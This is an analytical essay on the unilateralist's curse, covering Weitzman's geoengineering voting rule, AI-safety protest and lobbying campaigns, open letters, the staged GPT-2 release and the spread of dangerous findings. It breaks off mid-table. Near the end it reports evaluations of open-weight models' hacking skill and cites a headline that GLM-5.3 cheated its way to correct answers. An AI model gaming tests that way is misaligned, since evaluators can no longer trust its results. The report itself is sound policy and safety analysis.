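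In Weitzman's model, each nation has a preferred level of geoengineering. Its citizens lose λ for every unit above that level and 1 − λ for every unit below it. Weitzman sets λ above one half because he thinks too much geoengineering may be more dangerous than too little. The nations disagree because the climate affects them differently, whereas the agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model disagree because they make honest mistakes about a shared good. In both models, though, the most enthusiastic party decides if there are no rules.

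Weitzman's voting rule requires a fraction λ of the votes to raise the level and 1 − λ to lower it. He proves that the level at which no further change can pass also minimises the total loss. For example, suppose a fraction f of the voters want a project in a yes-or-no decision. Going ahead causes the others a total loss of λ(1 − f), and holding back causes its supporters a total loss of (1 − λ)f, so going ahead is better only if f is greater than λ. Weitzman proposes to count too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little. This makes λ three quarters, so a proposal to do more needs three quarters of the votes and a proposal to do less needs one quarter.

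The result still depends on the electorate. Suppose ten nations with equal populations want levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and λ is three quarters.

| Who decides | Resulting level |
|---|---|
| The most eager nation alone | 10 |
| The five most eager nations, by vote | 7 |
| All ten nations, by vote | 3 |
| All ten and five more that want none, by vote | 0 |

With one citizen per nation, the total loss to the original ten is 33.75 at level 10, 9.25 at level 3, and 13.75 with no geoengineering. In this example, the ten would therefore be better off with no geoengineering than with the level the most eager nation wants. If only the five most eager nations have the means to act, a vote among those able to act results in level 7, while a vote that includes the five extra nations results in level 0. Weitzman's theorem holds for each of these electorates, so it gives no reason to prefer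 one to another.

Weitzman's model takes the voting weights as given, and his practical proposal makes them proportional to population. He would like negotiators to agree on λ at a constitutional convention, long before anyone is ready to act, when they may not yet know which side they will be on. That would also be a good time to agree on the electorate, since nobody could choose it to suit a particular verdict. His theorem relies on everyone having the same λ, which he admits is a very strong assumption. He also says that his proposal is almost surely naive and that binding international votes have very few precedents.

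### Institutions and laws

Without such a vote, people who want to defer will mostly have to defer to existing institutions. Armstrong thinks these already keep the curse manageable in many fields, because societies adapt their institutions to past problems. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug, along with possible side effects. He thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch its dangers, even though the curse might seem to call for caution when many rivals are running similar searches. The action threshold is well above 1, since the drug reaches patients only if a series of other people approve it.

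This protection is weak if the people at the later stages think like those at the first. Armstrong's example is gain-of-function research on flu, in which scientists give viruses new abilities to study them. Such a virus could escape from a laboratory, or terrorists could copy the method. When critics raised these dangers, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviews by scientists with very similar priorities. They also gave little say to the people whom an escaped virus would infect. Armstrong doubts that procedures developed for ordinary research can cope with rare disasters. An AI company that relies on its own staff to review a release has a similar problem.

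Sometimes hardly any institution exists to defer to. Armstrong points out that governments in the 1920s were not set up to regulate pollution efficiently when lead was added to petrol. He thinks the product's designer should have taken much more care, because nobody else was likely to catch a mistake.

National laws can also recreate the curse between countries, because a company that can move its work abroad needs only one permissive government. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the nation with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Suppose that each of twenty nations follows the majority verdict of five independent experts on an initiative with a true value of −1. With the usual distribution of errors, each nation wrongly allows it only 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the twenty allows it is about 47%.

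Constantin, in *Against Multilateralism*, doubts that so many actions should need approval. In Sweden, for example, anyone may walk through the countryside, even across other people's land, without asking permission, provided they don't disturb the natural environment. Constantin accepts that powerful people who promise to help the public may harm it, but thinks that requiring everyone affected to consent would be extremely burdensome and would prevent too much, because trade and technology let strangers change each other's lives all the time.

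Constantin suggests other checks. The law can punish particular harms. People can protect themselves by using locks, leaving a bad employer, or heeding journalists and whistleblowers who are free to say whom to avoid. Contracts can give those who act on other people's behalf a share of the benefits they produce. These checks fall mainly on harmful behaviour, whereas a search for consensus makes every action harder, good or bad. The public can then deliberate about the rules and leave most individual decisions alone. *Defining the demos* similarly shifts the focus from who makes a decision to the limits on what people may do.

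This works well for harms that a court can put right, such as a broken window that a protester can pay for. It works badly for a disaster that nobody could compensate for, or for a new technology whose harms legislators haven't yet defined, and Armstrong expects future AI to bring both. Constantin concedes that whether people should want humanity to act more efficiently depends a lot on which threats they expect.

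Legislators also answer to particular voters. Arrhenius gives the example of Barsebäck, a nuclear power plant on the Swedish coast opposite Copenhagen. Sweden's parliament decided where to build it, and Swedes also controlled its maintenance rules and closure. All of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the plant, and the Danes would arguably have borne most of the harm from a serious accident, but they had hardly any democratic influence over these decisions. People outside the United States are in much the same position when American legislators decide what an AI company in San Francisco may release.

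## Protest and public campaigning on AI risk

Alistair asked about direct action after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangerous technologies, published an open letter in 2023. Its signers wanted AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if a pause couldn't happen quickly. Alistair thought people should press for this as climate activists do, with strikes by AI developers, slow marches that anyone can join, pickets, roadblocks, office occupations or even sabotage of computing equipment.

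When the critic brought up the unilateralist's curse, Alistair first thought the agents were governments, one of which might pause AI and leave its development to worse ones. The critic meant campaigners. Even after they cleared that up, the group under discussion kept changing.

### From LessWrong readers to climate experts

In the critic's example, LessWrong readers are both the people able to act and the people whose judgments count as evidence, since the majority's verdict is meant to show that the few who go ahead are probably wrong. The critic advised coordinating with more people but did not say whether these should be more LessWrong readers or people from elsewhere.

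Alistair asked whether the same argument would count against blocking fossil fuel companies. The critic thought it mostly wouldn't, because experts and elites widely agree that more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is bad, and there have been so many climate protests that another is unlikely to set the tone. The critic added that clumsy climate policies tend to cut emissions a little, whereas clumsy AI policies might do nothing to prevent extinction.

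The appeal to experts changes the question as well as the group, because the LessWrong readers had judged a tactic while the climate experts had judged a problem. A climatologist can be certain that emissions are harmful and still think that roadblocks make people hate the cause. If agreement about the problem is enough to justify a protest, a blockade of OpenAI might well meet that standard among LessWrong readers, many of whom think AI could kill everyone. If protesters need agreement about the tactic, the critic gave no evidence that climate protesters have it.

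Alistair's reply had the same weakness. It cited a 2021 survey in which 44 AI risk researchers gave a median estimate of 32.5% for existential risk. Many people who study AI risk presumably chose the subject because they were worried about it. The researchers were also estimating the danger, not the effects of a picket.

The number of earlier protests affects how much harm one more can do, though not who counts as a peer, and that number has grown since 2023. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes hunger strikes in the Bay Area, the UK and India, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at a San Francisco march in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Another march of that size is unlikely to have much wider influence. More AI protest is therefore acceptable under the critic's own test now than in 2023, partly because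 some people protested when the test weighed against it.

Violence is different because one attack can define a movement, however many peaceful marches it has held. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer reported that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but it can't control who claims to share its cause.

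### Briefing politicians on extinction

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity and escape its control. Its staff brief politicians about extinction risk in plain terms and ask them to take a public position. In February 2026 the plan's originator wrote that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers and that 112 supported its campaign. Before the campaign started, many policy experts had said that extinction and binding regulation were too far outside what politicians would discuss. Some had mentioned downside risks and recommended talking about current issues instead. The originator concluded that the experts were wrong.

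Support has grown since then. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) counts 125 supporters by 5 May, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff recruited them in sixteen months, starting with no parliamentary contacts. Nearly half of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters went on to sign. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a potential conflict of interest.

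These figures are good evidence against the warning that politicians wouldn't listen. They are much weaker evidence about downside risks, because a campaign can collect signatures and still do harm, for example by tying AI safety to a demand that later becomes partisan. Suppose a campaign that helps has an 80% chance of winning this much support, and one that does harm in the long run has a 50% chance. The support then multiplies the odds that the campaign helps by 1.6. An objection from one adviser who is right 75% of the time divides those odds by three, which more than cancels the increase. But an adviser who predicted that nobody would listen was badly wrong about politicians, so her other predictions about them deserve less weight too.

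A sceptic who replied to the originator's post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, and found little sign that the ones he looked up cared much about superintelligence. By May, about 46 MPs had signed, or 7% of the Commons. The statement is also fairly mild. It says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but it doesn't mention a ban.

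Some lawmakers have since gone further. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). AI agents had broken into real companies that summer, so the briefings don't fully explain their request. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and bills from backbench MPs rarely become law (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

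Other organisations had not briefed politicians, though doing so was apparently easy. The originator blames a mixture of fear, a wish to look respectable and close ties with AI companies, and says that together these keep leading people in AI safety to do something else instead. If this is true, the other organisations' inaction is weak evidence about whether the briefings were a good idea, because they would have held back either way.

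But the originator explains objections in much the same way, and asks readers who feel like objecting to consider why objections came to mind first. Someone who treats every objection as a symptom of a fault in the objector can never learn from one. The principle of independence forbids this reasoning, because the only evidence that the objector has the fault is that she objects.

The originator also thinks that people who believe AI could cause extinction, and who work on AI policy, have a duty to say so plainly to the public and to politicians. For these people, following Bostrom and colleagues' advice to "comply in action, defy in thought" would mean keeping quiet, because speaking is the action. If honesty is a duty, it holds no matter how many others disapprove. Still, a duty not to mislead a politician who asks is less demanding than a duty to seek out hundreds of politicians, and only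 the first seems exempt from the curse.

### The case against a movement

Many more people could start a popular movement than could arrange a briefing in Parliament. In September 2025, the writer Anton Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates who tried to build one would probably do more harm than good.

Leicht doubts that complicated arguments about losing control of AI can draw large crowds to protests. Organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, data centres or the power of technology companies, and those concerns could come to dominate the movement. A movement also needs simple demands that stay the same, whereas the policies that would actually make AI safer keep changing with the technology. Leicht cites a limit on systems trained with about 10²⁵ calculations as one example of a demand that would already be out of date. A year later,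 two members of Congress introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill uses the same number to define an advanced system. However, the bill would let an official adjust the figure every year, which partly answers the objection.

Leicht also worries about the effect on existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks popular opposition worked because politicians believed it was genuine. If safety funders had organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial. Expert organisations would suffer too, because the public would judge them by the movement's worst moments. Leicht accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate groups, but only when people can easily tell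 the two apart, and shared funders make this difficult.

Most of this harm would fall on other safety organisations, which share a reputation but can't stop anyone from damaging it. This makes Leicht's case a strong application of the curse, at least among safety insiders. The proposed remedy is for funders and respected organisations to stay away from movement-building. A new group would then have to persuade at least one funder as well as itself, though a movement could avoid this by raising money from the public.

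A participant in a 2023 debate about pausing AI opposed public pressure for another reason. The participant argued that it would lead companies to do safety work that looks good instead of work that is good, and that they might eventually replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations staff. The participant was particularly worried about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because it is technical, hard to explain and, in their view, best done inside the companies. But they also called the extra pressure to get things done a huge advantage, and thought that advocacy aimed at policymakers was already working. The objection therefore applies to ControlAI's mass emails and advertisements, but mostly not to its briefings.

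Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever constituencies have organised will shape the result. Populist politicians and opponents of data centres are already mobilising people, so a campaigner who asks what a movement is worth if nobody else starts one is asking the wrong question. Her choice affects only whether the movement includes people who worry about extinction. Leicht might reply that joining still ties safety organisations to whatever the movement does next, but the campaigner would do less harm by joining the movement than by creating it.

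The evidence from other movements is mixed. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, told Transformer that radical action can raise interest in an issue and help everyone who works on it. According to the group's research, the roadblocks made home insulation far more prominent, and moderate organisations then won policy changes. Rogers also said violence can bring down a whole movement. One campaign that lgonza compares with ControlAI's is Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 after about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. But climate change was already a familiar subject two years before the Act passed, whereas superintelligence was not when ControlAI began.

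### One campaign and four groups

Suppose one organisation is considering a public campaign to halt development of the most advanced AI. Whether it would be acting alone depends partly on which people it compares itself with.

Safety insiders have considered public campaigns for a halt more than anyone else, and they are divided about them. PauseAI has been running one for years, while Leicht opposes them. Transformer reports that in a survey from about 2024, 17 prominent safety experts named insularity and overly theoretical argument as the field's biggest mistakes. Their answers suggest some sympathy for public outreach, but the sample is small, and an expert can want more outreach without wanting a campaign for a halt.

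Counting only insiders as peers doesn't always lead to restraint. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay about slowing AI asked whether people around LessWrong had discounted outsiders so heavily that they planned more drastic actions than they needed to, such as using a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Another commenter answered that outsiders who come to worry about AI often make things worse. Both could be right. If hardly anyone outside the circle seems competent, insiders will find few outsiders whose objections count or whose help seems worth waiting for.

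The views of AI researchers are harder to determine. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask for a halt. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signers who disagree about whether to slow down at all, including a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. The letter is also not evidence of what researchers who didn't sign it think, or those who work at universities.

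The public seems to be the most favourable of the four groups. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In Britain, 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2025 that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. None of these questions is about a halt, and the British one doesn't mention speed.

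Polls like these also measure opinions about policy, not tactics. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still be furious when protesters block her bus. She may not share the campaigners' reasons either, since extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll cited by Transformer. Polls are therefore better evidence of how an electorate would vote than of whether a campaign would work. A campaigner trying to imagine a public vote on her roadblock can use them to learn what people think about safety rules, but she still has to guess what they think about the roadblock.

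Governments have mostly rejected campaigners' demands. The British government has opposed Sobel's bill and rejected a "kill switch" for AI models. According to The Standard, the Trump administration has rejected regulation that it considers overly burdensome and has ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. In practice, though, it may be stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think that a Senate bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

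Some legislators disagree with their governments, but one legislator can do little alone. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats held at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a halt, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Any one member can start the debate by introducing a bill, but changing the law takes several hundred votes.

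| Group | Who could act | What they seem to think | How independent they are | Whether the campaign looks like defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety insiders | Any organisation with some money or an audience | Divided over public campaigns | Low: they share reading, friends and funders | To those who think the field agreed to avoid publicity |
| AI researchers | Anyone can speak out, but a strike needs many | Over 1,100 company employees want tools to slow AI later, which is not support for a halt | Low within a company, higher across the field | To colleagues who expect safety advocates to be their allies |
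| The public | Anyone can start a campaign, but success takes very many people | Most Americans think AI is moving too fast | Varied experience, but much of the same news | Rarely: it is one campaign among many |
| Governments | Each can halt work on its own territory, but a worldwide halt needs all the leading states | The British and American governments oppose a ban | Low: they watch their rivals and hear mostly from industry | No, though a government that halts alone may look as if it has given in to rivals |

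lgonza found that industry outnumbered other voices by 8.7 to one in AI meetings with ministers at Britain's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025 (see the entry on whom governments hear from). Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but a view formed largely from those meetings adds less to the companies' view than one the minister reached separately.

The charge of defection is most plausible against insiders. For years many of them tried to influence AI companies from inside and avoided publicity, partly because they feared that attention would start a race. An organisation that had accepted funding or access on the understanding that it would avoid publicity would break faith by starting a public campaign. PauseAI never agreed to this, and some people's habit doesn't bind others who want the same outcome. PauseAI does owe the insiders a serious hearing of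 their objections, because they may be right about the harm publicity would do.

AI researchers can claim even less from a campaigner who has never worked with them. If they object because a halt would make them lose their jobs or their research, she is opposing their interests, as campaigners often do. If they think a halt would make AI more dangerous, for example by leaving it to less careful developers, their objection concerns the common good, and she should weigh it. Calling her campaign "defection" in both cases hides this difference.

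### Signing together

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Simon Willison. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They point out in the letter that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, put it more bluntly in a comment quoted by Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

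The signers describe a race rather than the unilateralist's curse, since a company could judge the dangers of AI perfectly and still not want to stop alone. The honest error behind the curse can arise in deciding whether slowing down would be a good idea. On that question, over a thousand signatures look reassuring because they clearly represent more than one optimist's judgment.

A letter shows only the people who agreed to sign, so a long list of names can come from the most optimistic members of a very large group. If organisers show a harmful proposal to 20,000 people, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, about 2,000 will sign even though nine in ten rejected it. Averaging the signers' opinions doesn't help much either. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, when the true value is −1, people who wrongly estimate it as positive have an average estimate of about +0.5, and adding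 more signers selected in the same way won't lower that average.

The signers also influenced each other. The 190 people who joined in the first five days could already see who had signed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An employee's signature is weaker evidence when her employer supports the letter than when it opposes it. The 1,324 signatures may therefore count as only a few independent judgements.

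Joint letters are safer than lone campaigns because the wording has to satisfy people who are only just willing to sign. A campaigner acting alone can demand whatever she likes, so the most extreme demand comes from the boldest person, whereas the organisers of a letter lose signatories if they demand too much. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires how well the letter balanced what it said against who would sign it. Its organisers asked for tools but left open whether to use them, so people who thought a slowdown premature could also sign.

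Reluctant signers can, however, weaken a good proposal, which is a mild form of spoiling. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, thinks that merely slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing to prevent extinction. He prefers an October 2025 open letter, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a prohibition on developing it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories soon after the letter's release.

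The October signers included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Their agreement counts for more than agreement between two people from the same circle, because they would be expected to disagree about most things. But neither is an expert on AI, and most of the 50,000 signers probably aren't either. The October list is therefore better evidence of how broad the support for a ban is. The July signers know more about the technology, but they asked for less.

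Whether either group is just a larger unilateral actor depends on what its letter can achieve without anyone else's agreement. Neither group can stop a training run. The July signers asked the US government to support an international effort, and a ban on superintelligence would also need governments, so many other people have to agree before the main request takes effect. But a letter can have some effects immediately, such as convincing the public that AI researchers are frightened, or making a proposal seem to belong to one party or company. When a letter has those effects, its signers are acting for everyone who works on AI, including the colleagues who declined to sign.

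Larger actors also don't remove the curse if there are enough of them, as with the twenty nations that each followed a majority of five experts. If fifty people could each launch a harmful campaign with a true value of −1, a launch would be nearly certain. If they instead formed ten groups of five, and each group followed its majority, the risk of a launch would fall to about 27%. But this assumes that people join a group before making up their minds. If they join because they already like the campaign, every group will vote for it.

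John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter because it helps establish common knowledge about the possible need to coordinate. This may be the letter's most useful effect on the unilateralist's curse. Before the letter, an employee who heard few colleagues complain in public could easily conclude that they had thought about the danger and weren't worried. Now she can ask some of the signatories what they think before she acts alone.

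The list would be even more useful if it showed how many people had declined to sign. Organisers could ask everyone they approach to sign, decline or say they haven't read the letter, then publish the totals without naming those who declined. A reader could then tell whether 1,324 signatures came from 2,000 people who had considered the letter or from 50,000.

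## Publishing research, releasing models and disclosing from inside a company

The group of people able to release a model, publish a dangerous finding or leak a document can be much larger than it looks, as it was when OpenAI withheld a model in 2019. The group looks small and easy to count because, unlike joining a march or signing a letter, these actions are open only to people who have the model, finding or document.

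### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full one for spam, fake accounts and false news. It knew some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so early on and to give the field time to discuss it. It released larger versions in stages over the following months.

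Many researchers thought OpenAI broke with their field's custom by withholding GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. EFF, a digital rights group, called the withholding a "unilateral decision" against the trend of full release. If the relevant group is language researchers in 2019, this is a fair description, and following Bostrom and colleagues' institutional norm might even have meant publishing, as was customary. But withholding a model doesn't settle the outcome as releasing it does, because any other laboratory that can build the model can still release it. A respected laboratory acting alone might still weaken the custom of openness, which was EFF's main worry.

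On 6 June 2019 Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project, and Google had given him free computing. He told Shevlane, who interviewed him for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, that the computing was worth around $43,000.

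Leahy read every reply and thought that perhaps a majority supported him. If he had treated the replies as votes, he would probably have released the model. He then talked for an hour with OpenAI staff, who told him more about how people might misuse it. This weakened some of his beliefs, but he still intended to release the model.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. He thought that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but that someone would eventually build a far more dangerous system, and he wanted AI researchers to have a norm of caution about releases before then. Leahy didn't want to become known as the first person to break that norm, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release the model.

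Shlegeris changed the description of the action from releasing a text generator, which many people could do, to being the first to override another laboratory's caution, which only one could do. EFF similarly complained that OpenAI was putting the custom of openness at risk. Both Shlegeris and EFF treat one actor as able to set a precedent for everyone, but they disagree about which precedent would be good, and counting the people able to release GPT-2 doesn't resolve that.

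Leahy also gave up less by holding back than it first seemed. In his *Addendum* he reported that his model was much weaker than OpenAI's. On one test, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He thought he could easily fix the model but decided not to try.

A LessWrong post, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, praised the episode as a way for the AI world to avoid the unilateralist's curse. One commenter thought Leahy's decision was purely symbolic and had a lot to do with status. The post's author replied that an hour with friendly people from a prestigious company hadn't changed Leahy's decision, but a later argument had. Another commenter suggested Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately before announcing anything, but Shlegeris confirmed he wouldn't have talked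 to Leahy without the public announcement. By announcing a plan and a deadline, Leahy let people he had never heard of find him and object. This works for a model, because people can discuss whether to release it without having a copy, but it works less well for a secret that someone would reveal by describing it.

### The people outside the conversation

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* described coordination as "difficult, but possible". OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. The follow-up also said it was often unclear whom to contact at other organisations.

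On 22 August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that it needed about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided. They argued that an "overwhelming number" of people could do the same, so OpenAI's strategy couldn't keep the model from an attacker. They also thought researchers needed such models to learn to counter machine-written text. They had tried several times to ask GPT-2's authors technical questions but got no answer. According to Shevlane, they didn't discuss the release with OpenAI's policy team, so nobody there had the chance to persuade them not to go ahead, as Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy.

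The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Its researchers had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from many organisations, but hadn't contacted OpenAI. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, so the students' release may not have been a mistake. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because malicious actors had to wait four to seven months longer to download a comparable model.

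We can estimate how long one person's restraint delays a model's release. Suppose that each group able to release the model would do so at an unpredictable moment, after two years on average, and that the groups decide independently. With six groups, the first release comes after an average of four months. If one of the six decides never to release, the average rises to 4.8 months. With only two groups, the same decision would raise it from 12 months to 24. Leahy's decision could have mattered a great deal if he and OpenAI had been the only ones able to build the model, but several other groups could build it too.

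Most of the organisations that could have released a large model in 2019 didn't, though few seem to have held back because they thought a release would be dangerous. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that releasing one would have been unfair to OpenAI, because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 thought people exaggerated the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues. AI21's choice is close to what Bostrom and colleagues mean by complying in action and defying in thought. An OpenAI employee said the chip maker NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. These organisations' restraint made an early release less likely, but it was weak evidence that releasing GPT-2 would do harm.

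Concern for reputation also restrains companies more than students. Leahy thought the mystique around GPT-2 would put off established researchers, but it made the project more attractive to him. A company can also block its employees' releases, which a university has little power to do. Shevlane notes that a single machine learning conference in 2020 accepted papers from researchers at nearly 500 organisations. OpenAI could realistically coordinate with the big companies, but many of the people able to replicate its model worked elsewhere.

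One team at Google was in a better position to stop them. Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce's researchers all used Google's hardware, and in practice the students also needed the team's agreement. This could have raised the action threshold to two, but a second party reduces the risk of a mistake only if it judges the action on its merits. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the team wanted researchers to publish papers that showed off its chips, and that it asked the students to release their model quietly.

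### How long a group of one lasts

The number of people able to build GPT-2 kept growing. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by June 2024 someone could train a model of that class for around $20, or 1/2,500 of what the Brown students had estimated. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a research group that released large language models. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* calls attempts to keep the technology away from particular people infeasible.

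In 2026 the same question arises about much more capable systems. Developers of closed models keep the weights (the learned parameters) private and control who can use the models, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

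The best evidence on hacking skills comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute matched each open model with the closed models that performed about as well.

| What the comparison covers | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
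| Long attacks on simulated networks, mid-2026 (AISI) | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Hacking skills, models from January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which the best open-weight model yet was still far behind at attacking software. AISI also warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

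Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but its decision alone would have determined who could use such a system only if nobody else could have built anything similar. Both of the models that surprised AISI date from April 2026, so Anthropic was almost immediately in a group of at least two. If open-weight developers catch up at roughly the usual rate, the group will include some that intend to publish their weights. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported in June that an AISI official put open models five to seven months behind. By late October the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 simulated attacks designed by the security company Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

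This changes the reasoning from the decisive case. A developer deciding whether to publish weights can realistically expect that holding back will delay access to them by some months, rather than prevent it forever. AISI treats this interval as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Once the weights are public, that time can't be recovered.

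People who favour releasing a model often argue, as Gokaslan and colleagues did, that others could build it anyway. If so, a release only brings forward harms and benefits that would have come anyway, so it does less harm than it seems to, but also less good. The argument also holds only if others are willing to release such a model as well as able to build it. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August 2019, and none of those OpenAI knew of had released a full-size model. If every able group assumes that another is about to publish, they may all publish a model that each would have preferred to withhold.

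### Dangerous findings

A research finding is harder to contain than a model because it may fit in a paragraph. Its authors can publish it, and so can anyone who has read a draft. Other teams may also rediscover it, which Shevlane argues is especially likely in AI, where progress is incremental and most of the techniques needed to replicate a model are already in the literature. The authors can roughly estimate the chance of rediscovery from how many teams were working on the previous step and how long ago the last missing piece became available. If a dozen teams have had all the pieces for a year, several may already have the finding and be withholding it.

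Authors can also share their work with selected people. In 2019 a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote convincing fake news. They held back the largest version at first, but the lead author gave it to researchers who emailed him. He thought the greatest danger was that nobody would be able to study such models and build defences before an adversary had one. He vetted the researchers lightly, by searching for each person's name online.

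Everyone who receives a copy of a model joins the group able to leak it. If fifty people receive one and each has an independent 2% chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Developers can avoid this by keeping the model on their own computers and letting outsiders send it questions, which some researchers call structured access. Outsiders can then study what the model does without having a copy to leak. This doesn't work for a written finding, because anyone who understands it can repeat it.

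The authors know the finding best, but they aren't necessarily the best judges of whether to publish it. A paper may help their careers, and they tend to share assumptions about how people will use it. With GPT-2, OpenAI asked outside groups to study risks that a language researcher would have had to guess at. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full version. A centre that studies terrorism found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, which was a reason against releasing it.

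How much a reviewer helps also depends on how many teams they cover. Suppose ten teams independently have the same finding, and each has a three-in-four chance of judging correctly whether publishing it would be good. Suppose also that outside reviewers are equally accurate and that their errors are independent of the teams'.

| Who has to approve | Harmful finding published | Good finding never published |
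|---|---|---|
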